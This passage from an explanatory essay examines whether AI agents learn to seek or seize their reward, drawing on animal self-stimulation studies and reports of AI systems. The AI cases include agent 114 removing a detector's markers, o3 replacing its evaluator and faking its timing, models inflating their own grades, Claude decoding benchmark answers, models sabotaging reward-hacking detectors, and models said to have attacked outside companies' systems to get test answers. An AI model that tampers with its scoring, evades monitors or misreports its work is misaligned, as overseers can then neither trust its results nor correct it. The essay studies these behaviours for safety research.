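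The "finders keepers" effect follows from temporal-difference learning. Suppose the can-collecting robot has learned to expect a reward of 1 whenever a can drops into the bin at the end of its shift. It then finds out that a 1 also appears in a memory cell. On the next successful shift, the prediction error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm changes nothing and the robot's new knowledge of the memory cell gains no value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. The protection disappears if the robot's existing predictions are poor, because each prediction error can then add value to its knowledge of the memory cell.

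Unlike this robot, if a language model understands reward before its reinforcement learning starts, its idea of reward can compete with other ideas for credit from the beginning. This makes Turner's 2025 correction very important, even though he presents it as one argument among several.

### Which motives would training keep?

Training might make a desire for reward common even if it is rare at first. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the AI that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high reward. A pattern counts as a motivation for something if it favours actions that it predicts will bring that thing about.

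One way to estimate how much influence a motivation will have once the AI is in use is to draw a diagram of cause and effect from the AI's actions to its reward, and from its reward to that influence. For example, a coding agent might get a reward for passing tests plus a score from a reward model. If a few of the tests contained mistakes, an agent that wanted to pass only correct tests would miss some of this reward, while an agent that wanted reward would pass the mistaken tests too.

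Suppose instead that the agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Training strengthens this motive if the agent can raise the number only by passing more tests. But if the agent can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, editing satisfies the motive without strengthening it, so the motive can fade.

Wanting reward is one way to score as highly as possible in this diagram. An agent with an unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, could score just as well by playing along during training to gain power later. Mallen and Shlegeris call this agent a schemer. An agent with a mix of narrow motives could also do as well, for instance by trying to pass tests where there are tests and flatter the reward model elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because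 it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about why reward is useful, and says the same of several related motives.

Training can't select between motives that produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An agent that had learned to want the score would have behaved the same way until somebody moved the coin.

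The outcome also depends on how much influence each motive has to begin with. Suppose that wanting to do the task as intended starts out with 1,000 times the influence of wanting to score well. If some tests are wrong, so that each round of training multiplies the odds in favour of wanting to score well by 1.01, the two motives have equal influence after about 700 rounds. If the reward always agrees with the intended goal, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. This example puts Turner's reply to the selection argument in numbers, but it also shows how a small, regular flaw in the reward could defeat that reply.

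Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to run until only the highest-scoring motives remain. Many language models finish training without ever trying tricks that would have raised their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. Developers also test models before release, and might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cared only about reward would accept and reveal its motive. A schemer has a reason to refuse, so such tests could remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers, which are more dangerous.

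The behavioral selection model treats training as one repeated situation, so its predictions would be poor if early accidents determined which motives an AI ended up with. For example, an AI that tried a trick clumsily, received a few penalties and never tried it again would not discover a subtler version that earned reward. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, and that this might matter more than anything else. He also expects AIs to influence one another's motives, much as people do through culture.

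### A toy model of varied training

*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay, turns part of this reasoning into equations. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into two kinds. In the first, the AI thinks about how the attempt will be graded and acts to score well. In the second, it uses skills specific to the task and doesn't think about grading. The essay calls an AI that habitually does the first a reward-seeker, which is a looser standard than Turner's. A reward-seeker might do every task exactly as intended if it thought the grader wanted that.

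The essay's main quantities are these:

- The skill gap is how much more reward the AI earns when it thinks about the grader than when it doesn't.
- Learnability is how fast each approach improves with practice. An approach also gets more practice if the AI uses it more often.
- Transfer is how much learning in one training environment carries over to others. Both the habit of thinking about the grader and the skill of doing it well can transfer.

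An AI trained in a single environment can come to rely on thinking about the grader if that approach starts with an advantage and task-specific skills improve too slowly to catch up. This can also happen without an initial advantage if the approach improves fast enough once the AI begins to use it. Otherwise the AI comes to rely on task-specific skills, because it uses them more often at the start and so they get most of the practice.

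A simplified calculation shows why more environments could change the result. Let p be the share of attempts in which the AI thinks about the grader, S the average reward for those attempts, and L the average reward for the rest. With the actor's update rule, the average push towards thinking about the grader is proportional to

p(1 − p)(S − L)

When p is tiny, training raises it very slowly, because training can reward an approach only when the AI uses it. As a result, 1/p falls at a roughly steady rate while the skill gap lasts. Suppose one environment can lower 1/p by 40 before the task-specific skills catch up. If p starts at one in a thousand, 1/p falls from 1,000 to 960, and p rises only from 0.1 per cent to about 0.104 per cent.

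Now suppose that the habit of thinking about the grader transfers completely between environments and the task-specific skills don't transfer at all. Training in 25 environments then lowers 1/p by a total of 1,000, which is about enough for the AI to think about the grader in half its attempts. If p started at one in ten thousand, it would take about 250 environments. In the essay's fuller model, too, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety training needs before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

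The essay also simulates varied environments by placing them at random in an abstract space, where more of what the AI learns transfers between nearby ones. More variety still favours reward-seeking, as long as thinking about the grader helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills do.

These are assumptions about training that nobody measured when building the model. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI that is thinking about the grader, an assumption the essay calls "probably pretty unrealistic". It assumes too that effects from different environments add together and that every attempt is one of the two kinds. The essay proposes testing all this on language models trained to reason about grading, first in single environments and then in several at once.

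One reader pointed out that the model ignores how much effort each approach takes. A single general skill might be easier to learn than hundreds of separate ones, which would favour reward-seeking. But if an AI has to master each task anyway before it can satisfy the grader, thinking about the grader only adds work. Another reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, so training on varied tasks might favour general skills unrelated to reward.

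The essay also deliberately leaves open what a reward-seeker would take its reward to be. It could be the grader's opinion, the update to its parameters or the number in a memory cell. An AI that had learned to ask what each grader wants would be more likely than Turner's robot to consider tampering, but it might be satisfied with pleasing the grader. Researchers have seen language models reason about their graders during training. This makes the hypothesis worth testing but doesn't show that variety caused the reasoning.

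The conditions in the table come mostly from these arguments and models, and some of the conditions could have opposite effects on the same agent.

| Condition | Favours a learned desire for reward | Hinders it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of tampering | The agent tampers during training and receives the reward | It never tampers, or finds out how only after it has formed other desires |
| Knowledge of reward | It understands reward before reinforcement learning starts, as language models do | It learns about reward late, when it can already predict its rewards from other things |
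| Visibility of the reward process | It can see a button, score or grader just before the reward arrives | The reward arrives unannounced, straight after the action |
| Exploration | The learning algorithm seeks out untried strategies | It makes small changes to what the agent already does |
| Planning | The agent predicts reward accurately even for plans it has never tried | Its critic attaches high estimates to familiar things such as cans in a bin |
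| Accuracy of the reward | Flaws in the reward regularly pay an agent that thinks about the grader | The reward nearly always agrees with the intended goal |
| Variety of training | There are many environments, and thinking about the grader transfers well between them | There are few environments, or ordinary skills transfer just as well |
| Cost of thinking about the grader | One general strategy replaces many separate skills | The agent needs the separate skills anyway |
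| Testing before release | Tests never make reward conflict with the task | Developers offer reward for bad behaviour and reject agents that accept |

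## Have systems that could edit themselves seized their reward?

Turner advises designers to keep a robot away from its reward button until the robot can predict how pressing the button would change it. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University did roughly the opposite with rats, running a wire into each rat's brain and letting the rat work the switch. The rats couldn't edit anything, but they had more direct access to their own reward than animals have in nature. A few human patients later had the same kind of access, and some computer programs have been able to rewrite the code that recorded their own success.

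### Rats that worked the switch

Olds found the effect by accident. In his own account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he had planned to explore a part of the mid-brain that controls sleep. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) describes how he put a rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through its electrode. The rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst.

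In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats send electric current to their own brains by pressing a large lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and did nothing for another 30 minutes. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and calculated the share in which the rat pressed at least once. If the share was higher while the current was on, they concluded that stimulating that part of the brain was rewarding.

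Under this measure, one press in half a minute scores the same as thirty. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates for rats in a similar box with a pedal, and these varied enormously with the electrode's position.

| Where the current went | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | About 25 in the first hour, then 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger and other drives | 400 to 1,100 |
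| Preoptic area | About 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |

Stimulating many parts of the brain had no such effect. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves at 36 of the sites, avoided the current at 11 and seemed indifferent at the other 29.

At the best sites, the rats learned extremely fast. After the first shock, a rat would sniff in the corners and handle whatever was in its way until it stepped on the pedal again. After the second or third press, it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second. Byrnes guesses that three presses of a reward button might be enough to teach an advanced agent what to want. The rats make this guess seem less strange, although their reward was unusually strong and immediate.

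Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze to test whether the pressing was only a compulsion that a small box brought out. The rats' average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and then 12 seconds. They had evidently learned that the goal was worth reaching. In another test, the rats had to cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation, and they tolerated more painful shocks to their feet than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would accept for food.

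Olds's records are less dramatic than the story often told, in which the rats pressed until they died. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24, which Olds took as a sign that it had had enough. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, does describe rats that press for a day or more until they "drop from exhaustion", which doesn't mean they died.

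The claim that rats starve themselves for stimulation has more support. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how hungry rats divided their effort between food and brain stimulation. Rats have given up food to the point of starvation in experiments that offered both together for a limited time each day. Because the rats could eat only during that time, any of it they spent on stimulation reduced their time to eat, so the results don't show that a rat with both available all day would starve.

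The experimenters could stop this by disconnecting the lever, and nothing suggests that the rats understood the wire or could have protected it. Monkeys may have come a little closer to defending their reward. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* repeats an unpublished story about macaques that refused to let go of the device that delivered their stimulation. The experimenter couldn't pull it away, so a mechanic at the air-force base rigged up a motor normally used to retract aircraft landing gear to do it.

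### Patients who worked the switch

The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients buttons that let them stimulate their own brains through electrodes. The best known is B-19, a 24-year-old man whom Heath was treating for depression. Heath was also trying to make him heterosexual, which has made the study notorious. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. His rate of about 500 presses an hour was a tenth of what Olds often saw with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus.

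Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure and warmth. The psychologist Kent Berridge doubted this after rereading the records in 2004. According to Gizmodo, he noticed that B-19 kept pressing but never said that he felt great. BBC's *The science of addiction* also describes a man who expressed no delight. Heath had reached a similar conclusion about two earlier patients. In the abstract of his 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, he reported that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

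Another patient had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, which reproduces part of a book by the physiologist José Delgado, describes the patient's 17 weeks with a device that stimulated several points in his brain when he pressed its buttons, and counted the presses. His favourite button made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came, and he often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which would be a sensible reason to press it. A high rate of pressing is therefore evidence that something about the current reinforces the pressing, which is all the argument about artificial agents needs, but it is much weaker evidence of how the person feels.

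The clearest human case of tampering is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), reported that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations and that she came to use it compulsively. According to extracts in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she frequently tampered with the device to try to get a stronger current. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She carried on despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm.

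Unlike the rats, she understood what the device did, and she tried to make it do more. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. We can't tell from one patient how common this would be, and most of her motives had nothing to do with the electrode. Her case does show that someone can know exactly where a reward comes from and still want it.

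### A heuristic that took the credit

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that came closer to real self-modification. It searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to one another as well as to outside problems. It also rated them by what they had achieved. Around 1983 a heuristic labeled H59 reached the highest possible rating. Lenat's team found that all it did was take a share of the credit for what other heuristics had accomplished.

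A hypothetical scoring rule shows how much a heuristic can gain this way. Suppose that every discovery is worth 100 points, which the program divides equally among the heuristics it credits. An honest heuristic that makes two discoveries alone earns 200 points. A parasitic heuristic that adds its name to 40 discoveries, each made by one other heuristic, earns 40 × 50 = 2,000 points without discovering anything. It also halves what the real discoverers earn for those discoveries, which further improves its ranking relative to theirs.

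The heuristics could modify the code that H59 exploited. The programmers fixed the problem by moving part of that code into a protected section that no heuristic could change. H59 did not resist the fix, because it was only a rule that happened to score well and contained no representation of the program around it or the people who ran it.

One heuristic, H59, corrupted the ratings that EURISKO used to judge which heuristics were useful. The program as a whole gained nothing from H59's rating and lost a reliable guide, so it is a little misleading to say that EURISKO seized its own reward. The distinction matters for any agent made of many competing parts, because a part can benefit from corrupting the score even when the agent as a whole would do better with an accurate one.

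Another program, GenProg, tampered with its evidence. It repairs faulty software by evolving many variants and keeping those that pass tests. One test compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file called "trusted-output.txt". GenProg produced a variant that deleted the file, and that variant passed the test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a trial. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent reads records of its past attempts at programming tasks, then proposes and writes an improvement to its own code. The system scores the new agent on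 a set of tasks and keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become the parents of later agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. The agents could change their tools, prompts and ways of working, but not the language model or the program that kept the archive and chose the parents.

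The tampering occurred in a separate run, in which Zhang and colleagues wanted to see whether their system could evolve an agent that didn't make up the results of commands. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed and explained what each had verified, though it had run none of them.

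They first needed a way to detect the false reports. Whenever the agent used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task for avoiding such imitations and a second point for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

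The run lasted 150 rounds and produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when no call had taken place. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In the change that produced it, the agent removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions told it not to alter them. The model could still invent test results, but the detector looked for those markers and could no longer catch it.

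Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking". In the terms that Everitt and colleagues use, it seems to be tampering with the information that the reward function receives. The scoring program ran exactly as written, but it relied on markers that the agent was supposed to leave alone. (The score isn't quite a reward signal in the usual sense, because it never changed the language model's parameters. It only affected which versions of the surrounding code had offspring.)

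It is unclear whether the agent knew it was defeating the detector. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from it. The replacement code still recorded every tool call, in a tidier format, and the comment beside it mentions only the change of format. A programmer who had never heard of the detector might have made the same edit while cleaning up. On the other hand, the agent had been told to leave the markers alone, which is a fairly strong hint that they matter. Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was more frequent when they didn't hide the detector. An agent that can read the detector can work out how to defeat it, which would explain the difference, but visible code may also be easier to break by accident.

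The researchers caught agent 114 by examining what it had done, using an archive that records every modification. Judged by score alone, it would have been the most successful agent of the run and a likely parent for others. Their other precautions, a sealed-off computing environment and strict time limits, would not have caught it, because it edited only code it was allowed to edit.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems that let an agent change more of its own machinery or that change how the search assigns credit. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so it may use an edit without testing it separately first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. If one descendant disabled a detector, its ancestors would presumably score better too, and the search would put more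 effort into that branch.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents might also edit the process that chooses parents. An agent could then get itself chosen without improving its score, much as H59 received credit without discovering anything. They mention keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to what Lenat's programmers did.

### Luck, selection and foresight

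A search can find a way to tamper without any plan. If each edit has a 1 per cent chance of disabling a detector, the chance that at least one of 150 edits does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The scoring then singles out that edit as a great success. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance per shift of overwriting its reward would probably never do it. A program that rewrites its own code is much more likely to tamper, because the markers are in files that it edits all the time.

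This makes the cases stronger evidence for some steps of the argument about reward seizure than for others. Olds's rats show that an animal can quickly come to value whatever leads to a reward, and will then work and suffer for it, but no rat worked out in advance that brain stimulation would be worth having. The woman with the thalamic electrode did plan, and her plans included tampering, but only after the electrode had given her the sensation, so her case is weak evidence that an agent would seek a reward it had never experienced.

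H59 and GenProg's variant needed no model of the world. Of these systems, only Agent 114 might have foreseen the benefit of tampering before receiving it, and the evidence for that is ambiguous. I wouldn't infer much about foresight from any of them.

Selection can produce behaviour that looks like deliberate concealment. In one experiment with simulated organisms, researchers tried to block mutations that made the organisms reproduce faster. After every mutation, the system paused, tested the mutant in a separate environment and vetoed it if it reproduced too quickly there. Mutants evolved that recognised the test environment and played dead in it, then reproduced rapidly once back in the main simulation. After the researchers removed the cues that identified the test, new mutants evolved that played dead at random, which sometimes got them past the veto.

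## Do language models tamper with their reward?

Unlike the simulated organisms that played dead, language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Many write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes covers how somebody will score the result. They can also explain what a reward function is, and developers often let them edit files, which occasionally include the program that scores them.

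Language models fit the argument about reward seizure only loosely, because most of their behaviour, including their ability to plan, comes first from imitating text. Developers start by training a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. They later apply reinforcement learning, with rewards from, for example, unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) or a second model that judges answers.

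The critic also matters less. PPO trains a critic alongside the language model, but developers usually discard it after training and deploy only the actor. REINFORCE doesn't use a critic at all. A finished model may have learned to estimate its chances of a good score, but it has no separate part for scoring plans.

Models usually receive no rewards once training is finished. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models get no reward for their scores on its tasks. If they cheat, it is probably because cheating was rewarded during training on similar tasks. Experiments on finished models can therefore reveal habits and motives learned in training, but they are only indirect evidence about an agent that keeps learning and consults a critic before it acts.

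### From flattery to an editable reward file

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned small dishonest tricks would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks in which the tricks became steadily more serious. The first task rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the final task, which they used only as a test, the model could edit the code for its own reward.

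The fully trained model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of those 45, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the other model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so luck can't explain the difference. When the researchers retrained the model not to use the early tricks, it tampered less often but didn't stop.

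Nobody had rewarded this model for editing its reward, which sets the result apart from EURISKO's parasitic heuristic. But editing a checklist that determines a score is close to editing the code that determines it. The experimenters had also designed the earlier tasks to reward dishonesty, and had left the reward file where the model would find it. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to game its tasks can lead it to tamper with its reward, at a low rate. It is much weaker evidence about models that were only accidentally rewarded for cheating.

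### Models that mark their own work

A model doesn't need access to its reward code if its developers ask it to grade itself, as some training methods do. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied this case, starting with a short proof. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action always brings a reward of 1, and that an honest action brings at most r, which is less than 1. Manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). Acting honestly once and then doing whatever pays best is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting the second from the first gives

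1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

If honest work earns at most 0.2, manipulation earns at least 0.8 more. The discount factor doesn't affect this because the manipulating action always works and always remains available, so an honest step gives up reward and gains nothing in return. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that risks permanent shutdown if it fails to seize its button.

Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three arrangements:

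- In the control, the model answered and the reward was its true score.
- In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still its true score.
- In the "selfgrade" arrangement, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here measures overlap with a reference summary, so 0.20 is less bad than it looks. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. It reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where an answer is either right or wrong. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

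Separating the grades from the reward reduced inflation on summaries by 0.37. Inflation of about 0.55 remained because the models were overconfident about their summaries even without the reward.

The models didn't have to understand any of this. The training method, REINFORCE, compared each reward with a running average of recent ones. If the average was 0.6 and the model gave itself a 1, the difference of 0.4 made a grade of 1 more likely next time, regardless of the summary's quality. Africa and Ting call the result wireheading because the model controls its own measurement. It could also count as specification gaming, since the reward program did what they had built it to do. Reinforcement learning found a shortcut that was always one step away, without any foresight.

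They add that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a more capable model. If the model understood that people use its grades to decide whether to deploy it, it might inflate those grades.

### Tests, timers and scores

In 2025, METR found models cheating on software development and AI research tasks, though nobody had set out to make them cheat. The clearest examples came from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. METR asked o3 to write a fast program to do a calculation. The program looked up the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

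Copying the scorer's answer is gaming, because the scorer works as built and correctly reports a match. Interfering with the timer falsifies a measurement the score is based on, and replacing the evaluator changes the scoring program, so both are tampering. METR uses "reward hacking" broadly to cover all three.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea.

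It also tried telling o3 not to cheat, and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
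| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result against Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the gap between 80 and 95 per cent is only three runs, which is too few to show that asking for the intended method backfires. None of the instructions helped much. METR concedes that the Alzheimer's story was contrived and that o3 could probably detect this.

Confusion about the task explains some cases but not this one. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to copy the answer and defeat the timer matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. That shows o3 could recognise the plan as cheating, though perhaps only when asked. People whom METR paid to attempt the same tasks also stood to gain from a high score, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

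### Mistakes that look like cheating

In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code that tried to read the answers to some contest problems, although it hadn't been given them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but admitted that it is odd to accuse a model of stealing answers that weren't there. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden. METR left that task out because the models might have forgotten the rule.

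*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in text versions of simple grid worlds, without training them on the tasks. The models regularly earned a high visible reward while doing poorly on a hidden measure of safety. Some behaved safely because they had misread the situation, and a more capable model might not make the same mistake.

Test scenarios can also be too artificial. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking Like Behavior in LLMs* turns several well-known experiments, including one in which models cheat at chess, into short scenarios that anyone can run cheaply. It warns that these may lose some of the realism of longer tests. A model that finds an unlocked scoring file in a puzzle might reasonably think that using it is part of the puzzle. METR raises this possibility too, especially for cybersecurity tasks, where the developers want the model to break into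 systems.

Newer benchmarks try to separate tampering from other kinds of cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems they could cheat on by writing the expected answers into their programs or by editing the test files, and checked separately for edits. They found that another language model was very good at spotting the unambiguous cases of cheating. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) count tampering with the evaluator as a separate category in machine-learning tasks where a single number decides success.

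### Longer plans in 2026

By 2026, models were taking many more steps to get a score. Rogero collects cases from several companies and testers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the encrypted answers online and decode them. It succeeded in two runs and failed in 16 others. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

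The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. The models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. For more than two months before that, they had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal software systems. At first they used it to pass messages to one another, and later they had an administrator's powers. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training, but the models found a new way in within days.

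The table sorts these and other cases. Its last column covers whether the model pursued a high score for its own sake, which is usually much harder to establish.

| Case | What the model did | Gaming or tampering | Evidence that it wanted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B grading its own summaries | Gave itself nearly full marks | Arguable | None, since simple repetition explains it |
| o3 on METR's contest problems | Replaced the evaluator | Tampering | Weak, since no reward depended on the score |
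| Claude Opus 4.6 on a web-search benchmark | Found and decoded the answers | Gaming | Weak |
| OpenAI's models in July 2026 | Broke into other companies' systems, apparently for test answers | Probably gaming | Moderate, since they kept finding new routes |
| Late versions of o3 in training | Followed what they believed the grader wanted | Neither | Fairly strong |

The distinction between gaming and tampering is a poor guide to how much harm a model did. A cyberattack that steals the answers to a test counts as gaming because it leaves the scoring program intact, while editing one line of a local test file counts as tampering.

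Cheating isn't always so obvious. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, their performance fell by about 15 per cent. The coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real software problems. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known fix instead of working one out. Whether this is cheating depends on what the test was for, since a programmer who looked up a published fix at work would be doing the job well.

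### When cheating pays in training

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when its training rewards cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

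The model learned to cheat and also started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems that monitored it and sabotage safety research. In one test the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, and in 12 per cent of cases it tried to make the code less effective. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from ordinary chats but, as Rogero notes, not from more complex tasks.

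The remedy that worked best was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated and was rewarded for it, but the cheating led to much less misconduct of other kinds. The rewards were the same in both cases, which is evidence against any theory in which the reward alone determines what a model comes to want. One plausible explanation is that the model had already learned from human writing that people who cheat against instructions tend to be dishonest in other ways, unlike people who cheat with permission. Rogero says that the method's success is still poorly understood and that it has known gaps.

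This model's training tasks were realistic, but the way it came to exploit them was not entirely realistic, because it had already learned about cheating from documents.

### Reasoning about the grader

The evidence so far is mostly about what models did. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also looked at what models wrote before they acted. They tried to train o3 not to misbehave covertly, and noticed that it sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of its alignment, and that this affected what it did.

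In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced the habit through saved copies, or checkpoints, of o3. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. In tests of alignment, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Broader reasoning about rewards, graders and oversight, which they call metagaming, rose in tests of ability as well. In one scenario, a late checkpoint deciding what to tell a safety board wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

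Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In one scenario the model wrote about as much as before, but more of its answers mentioned oversight. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this part of training. So models may come to think about the grader more often even when cheating seldom succeeds, perhaps because this also helps them do what the grader is meant to reward.

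Safety training then changed this reasoning differently across scenarios. The table compares the last checkpoint before safety training with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Answers that reason about oversight or reward | Answers with a misaligned action |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task that the model could claim to have finished | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| A quiz where a high score would stop the model's deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
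| Safety records that the model could falsify to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The result in the last row may be a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

Reasoning about a grader was rare in everyday use. After manual checks, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled staff conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. Such reasoning is also not misconduct in itself, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign in these checkpoints of the broad malice that Anthropic's study had produced.

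### Changing what a model believes about its grader

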